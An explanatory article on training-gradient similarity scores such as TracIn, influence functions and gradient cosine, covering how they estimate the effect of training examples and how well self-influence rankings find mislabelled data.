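# Training-gradient similarity for cleaning and pruning data, and when its scores can be trusted

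## What comparing two training gradients measures

Training-gradient similarity estimates how training a model on one example affects what it does with another. Nearly all current models, from small image classifiers to large language models, learn by gradient descent. This procedure works out how each of the model's internal numbers should change to improve its performance on an example, or a small batch of examples, and then makes a small change in that direction. The direction differs from example to example, and the changes from two examples reinforce each other if they point the same way or counteract each other if they point opposite ways.

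Researchers use scores based on this comparison to find mislabeled examples, to remove data that makes a language model less safe, and to choose a small part of a dataset to train on. The oldest score, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks, and *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler score called TracIn, which researchers were still extending in 2026. The scores estimate different things even though their formulas look similar, and some of the disagreement about how well they work comes from overlooking this.

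### Loss, gradients and steps

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy classifier may have two, and a large language model has billions. An example is an input paired with the answer the model should give, and the loss measures how badly the model did on that example. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the example's listed answer. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

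Suppose somebody raises one parameter by a tiny amount and watches the loss. The rate at which the loss changes is its derivative with respect to that parameter. The per-example gradient is the list of all these derivatives for one example, with one entry per parameter. Write g(z) for the gradient on example z. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters θ the other way:

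θ_new = θ − η g(z)

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, because going through the whole dataset every time would take too much computation. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, points out that a single step may not lower the total loss, and that progress comes from averaging over many noisy steps. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during a run. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter run of the same procedure that starts from the parameters of an already trained model and uses a smaller, more specialised dataset.

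### The effect of one step on another example

Take a second example, z′. How does its loss change when the model takes a step on z? If the parameters move by a small amount d, the definition of the derivative gives

L(θ + d, z′) ≈ L(θ, z′) + g(z′) · d

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A step on z has d = −η g(z). Putting that in gives the fact on which everything else rests:

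change in the loss on z′ ≈ −η g(z) · g(z′)

The quantity g(z) · g(z′) is the gradient dot product. If it is positive, training on z lowers the loss on z′, and if it is negative, training on z raises it. Pruthi and colleagues call the helpful examples proponents and the harmful ones opponents. The formula leaves out a remainder that shrinks with the square of η, so it is accurate for small steps but less so for large ones. The dot product estimates the effect of one further step on z, even if the model has never trained on z.

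Logistic regression with two parameters is enough to show this. The model takes an input x = (x₁, x₂), computes the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts it into a probability p that the label is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum is p − y, where y is the label, and the derivative of the weighted sum with respect to the weights is x, so the gradient is (p − y)x. Suppose three points, A, B and C, should all have the label 1, but C is mislabeled as 0.

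| Point | Input | Label in the data | Gradient at weights (0, 0) | Squared length at (0, 0) | Squared length at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1, correct | (−1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 0.011 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1, correct | (−0.5, −1) | 1.25 | 0.011 |
| C | (2, 1.5) | 0, wrong | (1, 0.75) | 1.56 | 5.89 |

At weights (0, 0) the model gives every point a probability of 0.5. The dot product of the gradients of A and B is 1.0, and that of A and C is −1.375. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A should therefore lower B's loss by 0.1 and raise C's by 0.1375. The step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.05), where B's loss has actually fallen by 0.095 and C's has risen by 0.147. Both estimated losses are too low because the logistic loss curves upwards, so its tangent at the starting weights always runs below it.

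The dot product of A's and C's gradients, −1.375, doesn't show which example is mislabeled. The dot product is symmetric, so it would be just as negative if A had the wrong label and C the right one. Here we can identify C because its gradient also has a negative dot product with B's (−1.25), while the dot product of A's and B's gradients is positive.

### When a wrong label shows up in the length

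The last two columns of the table hold the dot product of each gradient with itself, which is its squared length. This is the simplest form of self-influence, an example's score against itself. At weights (0, 0) it is useless for finding the bad label. C scores slightly higher than the others, but only because its input is longer. The wrong label stands out only once the model has learned the clean pattern, as it has at weights (1, 1). There the model gives A and B a probability of 0.95 for label 1, which leaves little error to correct, but it gives C a probability of 0.97 for label 1, although C's label in the data is 0. C's squared length is about 500 times A's.

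It can also fade again. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many photographs with flipped labels, but it later memorised those labels. They proved that a linear classifier goes through the same phases when the number of input dimensions is close to the number of examples. At first, the error p − y is similar in size for every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction. Errors on clean examples then shrink while errors on wrongly labelled ones grow, until the wrong labels dominate the gradient and the classifier fits them too.

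With two weights, the model cannot memorise the mislabelled point C, because C's input lies between those of A and B, and any weights that give both of them a positive sum also give C one. A third input that is 1 for C and 0 for A and B makes memorisation possible. At weights (1, 1, −7), the model still classifies A and B as before but gives C only a 3% probability of label 1. C's squared gradient length drops to 0.006, which is below A's 0.011 and the smallest of the three. Large networks have many spare dimensions of this kind, so a self-influence score depends heavily on when in training it is computed.

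### Dividing out the length

The gradient cosine is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. In the example, the cosine is 0.8 for A and B and −0.98 for A and C.

Those two values are the same at weights (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the dot product of A and B falls from 1.0 at the first setting to 0.009 at the second, and that of A and C goes from −1.375 to −0.25. In a model with a single output, the error is one number, and dividing by the gradients' lengths leaves only its sign. The cosine therefore cannot distinguish a pair of examples the model has yet to learn from a pair it has almost fully learned. It cannot serve as a self-influence score either, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1. Predicting a change in loss from a cosine requires multiplying the lengths back in.

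The reason to use the cosine is that a few training examples have very large gradients, which dominate the dot product. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared a range of scores on image, text and tabular data. The test was whether the highest-scoring training example for each test input belonged to the class that the model had predicted. The gradient cosine passed 99.6% of the time on average, the gradient dot product 70.1%, and the influence function 37.2%. In a harder version, where the top example also had to come from the same hidden subclass, the cosine passed 75.3% of the time and the dot product 40.3%. In the failures, the same few training examples with very large gradients scored highest for test inputs of every class.

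These results support using the cosine to find examples that look alike to the model, but they do not establish that it predicts the effect of training any better. Hanawa and colleagues wanted explanations that a user would find plausible, and an example from another class can be an implausible explanation and still have the largest effect on the loss. Liu and Pruthi (2021), who helped develop TracIn, make a similar distinction in their blog post *TracIn*. They keep the gradient lengths when estimating influence and normalise them away when clustering images. Among pictures of zucchini, the normalised version put sliced zucchini, piles of zucchini and zucchini on pizzas into separate groups.

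Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, show that each score approximates the effect of one step by a different training procedure. Plain gradient descent gives the dot product. A procedure that rescales every step to the same length gives the dot product divided by the length of the training gradient. For a fixed test example, this ranks training examples in the same order as the cosine. Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, gives the influence function. Isonuma and Titov match the cosine to Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses, but the match is loose because Adam rescales each parameter separately. Some scores for choosing fine-tuning data model this rescaling directly.

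### Adding up a whole training run

A dot product at one checkpoint describes one further training step. TracIn extends the idea to a whole training run. Pruthi and colleagues start from an idealised version in which each step trains on one example. They define the influence of z on z′ as how much the loss on z′ falls in total over the steps that use z.

This definition has a convenient property, which they state as a lemma: the influences of all training examples on z′ add up to exactly the total fall in the loss on z′ between the start and the end of training. The proof is bookkeeping. Every step belongs to some example, so the changes at single steps sum to the overall change. Run one pass over the three points, in the order A, B, C, from weights (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, and watch B's loss:

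- the step on A lowers it by 0.095
- the step on B itself lowers it by another 0.095
- the step on C raises it by 0.135

The sum is a fall of 0.055, from 0.693 to 0.638, as the lemma requires.

The property holds only roughly if we replace each exact change with its first-order estimate, the learning rate times a dot product. The three estimates are 0.100, 0.101 and −0.123. Each is off by at most about a tenth, but they sum to 0.078 instead of 0.055. The approximation can be good at each step and still estimate the total poorly, because small errors with the same sign add up while the helpful and harmful contributions largely cancel.

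Pruthi and colleagues tested the first-order estimate for single training steps on a classifier with three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted and actual change in loss at every step and found a correlation of 0.978. This strongly supports the derivation at ordinary step sizes. However, a correlation would not reveal a consistent bias like the one in the three-point example, since it would stay high if every estimate overstated the improvement by the same proportion. The test also covers only the effect of whole batches. TracIn can divide its estimate among the members of a batch because the batch gradient is the average of their gradients, but the actual change in loss has no exact division to check those shares against.

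Replaying every step of a long run is out of the question, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(z′)

where gᵢ is the gradient at checkpoint i and ηᵢ the learning rate around that time. The formula treats the run as if it had visited each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next. It also ignores the order of the visits, which Pruthi and colleagues count as an improvement, since the order would differ in another run anyway.

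The choice of checkpoints matters more than you might expect from the simple formula. Gradients are tiny once training has converged, so the last checkpoints add little. In the three-point example, A and B have a dot product of 1.0 at the start and 0.009 at weights (1, 1), so the start accounts for almost all of the sum over both settings. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the final one did. Pruthi and colleagues advise using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily and leaving out the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates.

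A looped transformer is a language model that applies the same block of parameters to its own output several times. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) split the TracIn score into one part for each pass through the block. The parts add up exactly to the usual score, so a total near zero may hide a large helpful effect in early passes and a large harmful one in late passes. Effects can also cancel in the sum over checkpoints, when an example helps early in training and harms later. Kaissis and colleagues prefer TracIn to influence functions because it applies at any point in training, without a converged model, and because it splits cleanly into parts, which a formula with an inverted curvature matrix does not obviously do.

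When z and z′ are the same example, the sum over checkpoints measures the example's influence on itself during the training run, called self-influence. Kaissis and colleagues treat self-influence as a sign of memorisation, and Pruthi and colleagues used it to rank images whose labels they had altered.

### Retraining without the example

Many people who ask about the influence of an example z want to know what the model would do if z had never been in the data, which is a different experiment. The leave-one-out effect is defined as the difference between the loss on z′ after training on all the data and the loss on z′ after training without z. Computing it for all n examples takes n extra training runs, which rules it out for any large dataset.

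The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It gives z a little more or less weight in the average loss and asks how the best parameters shift in response. For the removal of z the estimate is

change in the loss on z′ ≈ (1/n) g(z′) · H⁻¹ g(z)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive value means that removing z would hurt z′, so z was helpful. Signs are a common source of confusion here. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out in their review, the standard definition concerns adding weight to z, which puts a minus sign in front and makes positive scores the harmful ones. TracIn's convention is the reverse.

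Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the gradient dot product, up to the factor 1/n. Koh and Liang describe this correction as the resistance of the other training points. The effect of z is large if it moves the parameters in a direction that barely raises the loss on the other examples, and small if that direction raises their loss sharply.

Correcting for the Hessian can change a score's sign as well as its size. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. This was inevitable because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. With the Hessian, many of the 7s scored as harmful.

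The three points show this reversal. Trained on A, B and the mislabelled C until the loss stops falling, the weights settle near (−0.47, 0.92). There the gradient dot product of A and B is 0.41, so one more step on A would lower B's loss. Yet the influence function estimates that removing A would also lower B's loss, by 0.09. Both are right, because a step on A helps B at the current weights, but A's main role in the finished model is to keep C from pushing the first weight lower. Without A, the model can separate B from C by relying on the second input, which is larger for B. Retraining on B and C alone confirms that removing A helps, as the two are easy to separate and B's loss falls from 0.23 towards zero. The influence function gets the sign right but underestimates the size, as one might expect, because it is a formula for tiny changes in an example's weight and here a third of the data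 is removed.

Neural networks raise two difficulties. First, the Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations, so everybody works with approximations. Second, the derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and the Hessian may not even have a usable inverse. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual fix, which is to replace the Hessian with the better-behaved Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal.

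What does the repaired formula estimate? Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared it with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. They traced the gap to five sources, of which three did most of the damage:

- Real retraining starts from fresh random parameters and may end up somewhere else entirely, whereas the formula starts from the trained model.
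- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
- Most networks stop training before they have converged, so a retrained model differs partly because it has trained for longer.

The errors from the approximation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate estimate of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. This is how the model would change if z were removed while its other predictions were kept close to their current values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets the formula the same way for language models.

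Koh and Liang had earlier found that their estimates agreed with retraining for a small convolutional network, but they retrained it for 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, not from scratch. Their comparison therefore leaves out the first item on the list above. Another problem is how much influence scores vary from one run to the next.

The leave-one-out effect is not always the right thing to measure. Pruthi and colleagues object that it fails on duplicates. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one changes almost nothing, so each copy gets a score near zero even when the pair matters a lot. TracIn credits both copies for the training steps they caused, which may suit someone tracing where a behaviour came from, but not someone about to delete one example and retrain.

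### Similar input or similar error

In the logistic example each gradient is an error, p − y, times an input x. The dot product of two such gradients therefore splits into two factors:

g(z) · g(z′) = (p − y)(p′ − y′) × (x · x′)

For A and B this is 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, and for A and C it is −0.25 × 5.5 = −1.375. A's input is more similar to C's than to B's, but A and C have different labels, so their gradients conflict.

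The same holds for the last layer of a neural network classifier, which turns the activations, the network's internal summary of the input, into a score for each class. Pruthi and colleagues show that this layer's gradient is an error vector multiplied by the activations, and that the dot product of two such gradients is the dot product of the error vectors times the dot product of the activations. The error vector is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. So a high similarity score may mean that two inputs have similar activations, or that the model makes large errors in the same direction on both. Two nearly identical inputs will score close to zero if the model's error on one of them is already close to zero.

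Liu and Pruthi give an example that is hard to understand without the split. Their test image shows a zucchini in a car seatbelt. Training images of zucchini are proponents and images of seatbelts are opponents, as expected, but an image labeled "sunglasses" is also a proponent. It contains a seatbelt, so training on it teaches the model not to answer "seatbelt" whenever one is visible, a mistake the model might make on the test image.

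Hanawa and colleagues derived the same split for the cosine and found that similarity between error vectors explains much of the cosine's success in picking out examples of the right class. The error vectors of two examples never have a negative cosine if the labels match, but they can if the labels differ. For finding the right subclass, the error vectors alone did little better than chance, so the information had to come from the rest of the gradient.

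For some parameters, the gradient depends almost entirely on the error. The gradient of a bias, the constant that a layer adds to each of its outputs, doesn't include the layer's input. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) examined a small network that sorts news articles by topic. Only 102 of its 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases. Over the training data, the bias gradients nonetheless had a greater total length than the gradients of all the other weights. The biases barely moved during training because the gradients from different examples cancelled out. When Yeh and colleagues tested TracIn by deleting the top-scoring examples and retraining, they found that leaving out the biases gave better scores.

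Gradient similarity also depends on the layer. In that network, the average cosine between the gradients of two different examples was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. Many implementations use only last-layer gradients because they take little compute, but these gradients are more alike across examples and so separate them less well. Yeh and colleagues limit the finding to classifiers in which every layer was trained.

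In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of error-times-activation products, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), as Kaissis and colleagues explain. Comparing the gradients of two texts adds up a term for every pair of tokens across the two texts, so the score mixes the similarity of the whole answers with the similarity of many small parts.

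Ren separates the same ingredients for a whole network. The effect of a step on input x, with answer y, on the log-probabilities that the model gives for another input x′ is

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the prediction gap, the difference between the model's prediction for x and the label in the data. It is the only term that depends on the labels. K compares how the parameters affect the model's raw outputs on the two inputs. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to language models to see how training on one prompt changes the response to another. Because a response is a sequence of tokens, the analysis covers only the first token, where the formula applies unchanged.

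To compare inputs without the influence of their errors, one can take the gradient of the model's output instead of its loss, as Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) do in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. Their method measures how much the output for x′ would change if training changed the output for x by a small amount. They had trained a network to align maps of buildings with satellite images, and although its training examples were badly aligned, it cut the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5, apparently by averaging out the mistakes in similar images. To test that explanation, they had to count the images that the network treats as similar. Loss gradients were unsuitable for this because, in a network trained on noisy labels, the errors that remain at the end of training point in random directions.

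For the three points, the output gradient is the input. A and C are the most similar pair by Charpiat's measure, with a cosine of +0.98, but the most opposed pair by the loss gradient, with a cosine of −0.98. A search for wrong labels needs the loss gradient because only that gradient depends on the label, but it also reflects whatever else contributes to the error.

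## Finding mislabelled examples by the effect of each example on itself

Most of what a model learns about an example comes from other examples. An image classifier trained on thousands of trucks will usually recognise another truck, even in a photograph it wasn't trained on. But if a truck is labelled "frog", the other trucks train the model to answer "truck" and the frogs look nothing like it, so the model can learn the wrong label only from the mislabelled photograph itself. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) gives the same explanation for the high scores of bad sentence pairs in a translation dataset. The model has to memorise these pairs word for word because it cannot infer the label from similar examples.

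Self-influence measures this dependence. If you retrained the classifier without the mislabelled truck, its loss on that photograph would rise a lot, whereas leaving out a correctly labelled truck would hardly change the loss on that truck. A high score suggests that the rest of the data does not support the label. Wrong labels often lack this support, but some correct labels do too.

### Sorting the training data

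To find mislabelled examples, one trains a model on the uncleaned data, saves checkpoints, computes the TracIn score of each example against itself, and sorts the examples from the highest score to the lowest. Someone reads down the list and corrects the wrong labels, or a program deletes a fixed share from the top. The ranking itself requires no clean data, and scoring an example requires only its own gradient, not a comparison with every other example.

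Pruthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in 2020. To imitate human mistakes, they trained a model on the correct labels, then replaced the label on 10% of the training images with the wrong class to which this model gave the highest probability. A 56-layer network trained on the altered data reached 87.0% accuracy on test images, down from 93.4%. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the altered images. The same share of the rankings from influence functions and representer points (which split a prediction into contributions from training examples) contained less than half of them. At least 40% of the images in that part of the TracIn ranking therefore had a wrong label, compared with 10% in a random selection.

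By the end of training the network had fitted 99.6% of the training labels, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong ones. A score from the final checkpoint alone would have missed many of them. Pruthi and colleagues used a checkpoint from every 30th pass over the data, and found that different checkpoints revealed different mistakes. The checkpoint from pass 30 ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the one from pass 150 ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learns some classes earlier than others. TracIn, their method, has done reasonably well against newer ones on this kind of test. On MNIST with 20% random wrong labels, it did about as well as *f-INE* (2025), a score designed to allow for the randomness of training.

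### What the gradient adds to the loss

The 2020 experiment did not include the simplest alternative, which is to sort the examples by their loss. Mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss, and a loss takes much less computation than a gradient.

Without a curvature correction, self-influence at one checkpoint is the squared length of the example's gradient. In logistic regression this is (p − y)² times the squared length of the input, while the loss is −log(1 − |p − y|). Both grow with the error |p − y|, so self-influence and loss rank examples in the same order when their inputs have equal length.

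With several classes, the score also depends on how the model divides probability among the classes other than the listed one. In the last layer, the squared gradient length is the squared length of the error vector times the squared length of the activations. If a model gives the listed label a probability of 0.1 in a ten-class problem, the loss is 2.3 however the remaining 0.9 is divided. If it all goes to one other class, the error vector has a squared length of 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. If it is spread evenly over the other nine, the squared length is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. An example that the model confidently assigns to another class therefore scores higher than one for which the probability is spread evenly, although their losses are equal. This should help in finding wrong labels, but it changes the score by less than a factor of two. The score also depends on the length of the activations,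 which has nothing to do with the label.

So at a single checkpoint, last-layer self-influence should not be far better than the loss. Yet Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, found very large differences between TracIn and loss ranking. They mislabelled 20% of the examples in three image datasets and in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For GSM8K, they replaced the correct answer with another number and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that appeared in the top 20% of each ranking. This would be 20% for a random ranking and 100% for a perfect one.

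| Score | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 28.7 | 21.2 | 19.5 | 28.4 |
| Influence function | 42.2 | 21.1 | 19.1 | 67.2 |
| TracIn | 79.5 | 76.3 | 46.4 | 78.4 |
| Diff-In | 91.4 | 88.2 | 53.6 | 86.1 |

Tan and colleagues propose Diff-In. Like TracIn, it follows the training run, but it aims to estimate the leave-one-out effect and corrects for curvature at each step.

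The influence function uses only the finished model. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet it did no better than the loss, and both were close to a random order. TracIn uses gradients from earlier in training and did far better. This suggests that on images much of TracIn's advantage comes from the earlier checkpoints rather than from using gradients. Averaging the loss over the same checkpoints would test this, but Tan and colleagues did not include that score in their comparison. On GSM8K, however, the influence function found 67% of the wrong answers with the finished model alone, against 28% for the loss, so the gradient and its curvature correction must have contributed something.

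Finding these errors is worth some effort. When Tan and colleagues retrained the language model without any of the wrong answers, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.7% to 92.3%.

Other work is less helpful on this comparison. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend self-influence over the size of the loss on theoretical grounds but do not test the two against each other. For decision trees, which lack gradients of this kind, *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) includes loss ranking among its methods for finding wrong labels and calls it a "simple but effective baseline".

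Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, object to gradient self-influence altogether. They argue that it measures only the length of the gradient, so a mislabelled example can score below a clean one, for example when the model has memorised the wrong label. Their alternative mostly uses forward passes, which compute a model's output and loss but no gradient. On one vision model, computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as a forward pass and used five times the memory. They take the trained model, push it a few steps in the direction that raises the loss on the training set, and record how much the loss on each example changes. A clean example has similar examples to support it, so its loss should change less than a mislabelled one's.

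Ko and colleagues tried this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images after assigning 20% of them to random classes, and report finding over 80% of the mislabelled images among the first 300 they checked. That can't mean 80% of all 400 reassigned images, which would be 320. But if about a tenth of the random assignments returned the original label, as expected with ten classes, only about 360 images were mislabelled, and nearly all of the 300 checked would have been among them. With the influence function, they had to check 75% of the data to find as many. This is strong evidence against using a score from the finished model, but they did not plot TracIn in this test, and its use of earlier checkpoints is meant to address the problem they describe.

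### Rankings from different runs and models

A self-influence ranking would be a poor guide to the data if retraining the model changed it completely. Earlier studies had found this kind of instability in the influence of one example on another. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) asked in *Make Every Example Count* whether self-influence is more stable.

They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long inputs, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. They also trained a translation model from scratch on Paracrawl, 100 million German–English sentence pairs collected from the web. They trained each model twice, changing the batch size, data order and starting parameters all at once, and compared the two rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

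For TracIn, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.95 on Natural Questions and 0.87 to 0.90 on Paracrawl, depending on the layers. Scores with a curvature correction were less stable, at 0.78 to 0.93 on Natural Questions and 0.73 to 0.77 on Paracrawl. The top of the list, which is the part people use, varied more than these correlations suggest. On Paracrawl, the top tenths from the two runs overlapped by about 64% for TracIn and by 41% to 51% for the corrected scores. Bejan and colleagues point out that over 90% of Paracrawl is noise, so which bad pairs reach the top tenth may not mean much. The translation model was also trained from scratch, which may matter because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal.

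The rankings were much less stable when the model changed. The correlation of the corrected scores was 0.43 to 0.63 between versions of LongT5 with 220 million and 770 million parameters. It was 0.29 to 0.59 between two versions of the same size with different attention mechanisms, which combine information from different positions in the text. Corrected scores from the last layers, which had been the most stable between runs, were the least stable between models.

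An example's self-influence therefore depends partly on the model, perhaps because a small model may have to memorise an answer that a larger one can work out. A small model may be a poor substitute for a large one when scoring the large model's training data, and Bejan and colleagues advise caution about moving scores between models of different capacity.

### Deleting the highest scores

Bejan and colleagues then deleted the examples with the highest self-influence and trained again. Translation improved the most. A model trained on all of Paracrawl scored 21.36 BLEU on a test set of news articles, while one trained on only the 10% of pairs with the lowest self-influence scored 30.45. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

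They report no result for a random 10% of the pairs, but it would probably have been close to the full-data result. Training used 25.6 million sentence pairs (200,000 steps of 128), so even the full-data model saw only about a quarter of the corpus. Discarding 90% of the pairs did not shorten training, so the improvement is most likely due to which pairs were kept.

The scores for Paracrawl, however, came from a model trained on cleaner translation data, not on Paracrawl itself, so this approach requires clean data to begin with. The scores indicate how badly each pair fits what a reasonably good translation model has learned. The scores also included a curvature correction. Filtering by uncorrected TracIn scores from one checkpoint gave 27.87 BLEU, still well above the starting point.

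On question answering the outcome depended on the test set. These results use F1, which measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the reference answer:

| Training data | Test data | Share removed | F1 with all data | F1 after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 10% | 63.97 | 63.06 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 2% | 80.17 | 79.72 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 10% | 80.17 | 76.96 |
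| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | 20.55 | 23.52 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 10% | 20.55 | 21.85 |

TriviaQA consists of questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts and contains few errors, so its highest-scoring examples are mostly difficult rather than mislabelled, and removing them hurt performance. Filtering Natural Questions helped only when the test questions came from a different source. Bejan and colleagues suggest that training and test data from the same source share systematic mistakes, so a model that learns these mistakes scores higher on the test. If so, a test set from the same source will understate the benefit of cleaning. The table may slightly overstate the gains, because each figure is the best result from three choices of layers.

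### Inserted errors and natural errors

In nearly all tests of self-influence, experimenters insert the wrong labels themselves so that they know which ones they are. Bejan and colleagues, for example, shuffled the answers to 10% of Natural Questions. With last-layer scores, 94% of the altered examples were in the top 30% of the ranking, but only 29% were in the top 20%, which is not much better than the 20% expected by chance. About 65% therefore ranked between those two cutoffs. Bejan and colleagues think that other unusual examples took the top places.

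Natural Questions also comes with 205 randomly chosen examples that experts checked by hand, so it was possible to see where real mistakes ranked. None of the naturally wrong labels were in the top 20% of the ranking, so deleting the top 20% would have missed them all. Most were in the middle and at the bottom. Examples with a correct label but the wrong Wikipedia passage were spread almost evenly over the lower 80%. The exact proportions are uncertain because the sample is small. If it resembles the whole dataset, where 16% of annotations are wrong, it contains only about 33 bad examples of all kinds.

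One likely reason real mistakes score so low is that people and automatic procedures make the same mistake repeatedly, and training on one instance of a mistake helps the model fit the others. The three-point logistic regression example, in which C is the mislabelled point, shows how this works. When the model is trained until the loss stops falling, C has the highest self-influence, with a squared gradient length of 2.31 against 1.28 for A and 0.20 for B. If the dataset instead contains three copies of C, all with the same wrong label, each copy has a squared length of only 0.61 after training, while that of A rises to 3.04, so A looks like the mistake even though its label is correct.

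George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 19 text and tabular datasets and about 3 million trained models. They produced one set of errors by giving 30% of the examples random labels. The other set came from imperfect rules of the kind experts write to label data automatically, which tend to mislabel similar examples in the same way. They tested ten detection methods, including TracIn, curvature-corrected self-influence and loss ranking. Models trained on the filtered data generally did worse when the original errors were rule-based than when they were random. There was also no clear correlation between a method's performance on one kind of error and its performance on the other, so a good result on random errors is weak evidence that a method will work on a real dataset.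 The study used linear models and decision trees, so this finding may not fully carry over to neural networks.

The examples with the highest self-influence are sometimes real labelling mistakes. Zhu and Cangelosi computed curvature-corrected self-influence on the original MNIST labels and judged 16 of the top 20 images to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Some of the "3"s, for instance, looked more like an 8. MNIST has few errors and most of its digits are easy to read, so an odd image has few others like it. In Natural Questions, by contrast, about a third of the annotations are debatable. The MNIST result also covers only 20 images out of tens of thousands, and does not show how many errors ranked lower.

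More recent work has not settled the matter for language models. Tan and colleagues' GSM8K test used inserted errors, and so did *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), which altered 10% of the labels in an image dataset. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) studied existing annotation errors in three Russian text datasets with between 2,300 and 49,000 training examples, but it compared two methods that use a model's predictions instead of its gradients. It found that the benefit of filtering depended heavily on the dataset's size and how many errors it initially contained.

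### Rare, hard and wrong

Even a perfect measure of how little support an example has from other examples would not show whether its label is wrong. A correct label on a very unusual photograph also has no such support, so the model has to memorise it as it would a wrong label. Ambiguous questions, difficult questions and examples from a different source than the rest can also score high.

George and colleagues used TracIn scores to pick out the most suspicious photograph in each class of CIFAR-10. These included a windsurfer labelled "ship", a dog that looks like a cat, and a close-up of the front of a truck. The windsurfer is arguably a labelling error, but the close-up is just a truck from an unusual angle. In a dataset of easily confused animals, the most suspicious images included drawings of a cheetah and a wolf.

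They also point out that "mislabelled" is not always well defined. Suppose that 99% of examples with a certain description belong to one class and 1% to another. Someone who only wants high average accuracy can count the 1% as mislabelled, but someone who cares about how the model treats a small group of people cannot, because the rare examples may be the only ones from which the model can learn about that group. In their benchmark, the detection methods usually removed a larger share of the smaller classes, which made unbalanced datasets more unbalanced. Filtering each class separately, which keeps the class proportions fixed, made little difference to the final loss on most datasets.

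One way to distinguish rare examples from wrong or ambiguous ones is to create additional versions of each example, such as by cropping or mirroring a photograph. George and colleagues reason that a rare but correct example should become less suspicious as the model sees more like it, whereas more data will not help where the input doesn't determine the label. This seems sensible for unusual photographs, but it is less clear how to apply it to a trivia question.

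A low score does not guarantee quality. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* found that some of the Paracrawl pairs with the lowest self-influence were very short segments, which are clean but of little use for training a translation model. Some methods that score examples by gradient length keep the high-scoring ones instead of removing them, assuming these are the informative ones.

### Choosing where to cut

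This makes it hard to decide how many of the ranked examples to delete. The best share to delete was 90% for Paracrawl and zero for TriviaQA, and the scores have no natural threshold.

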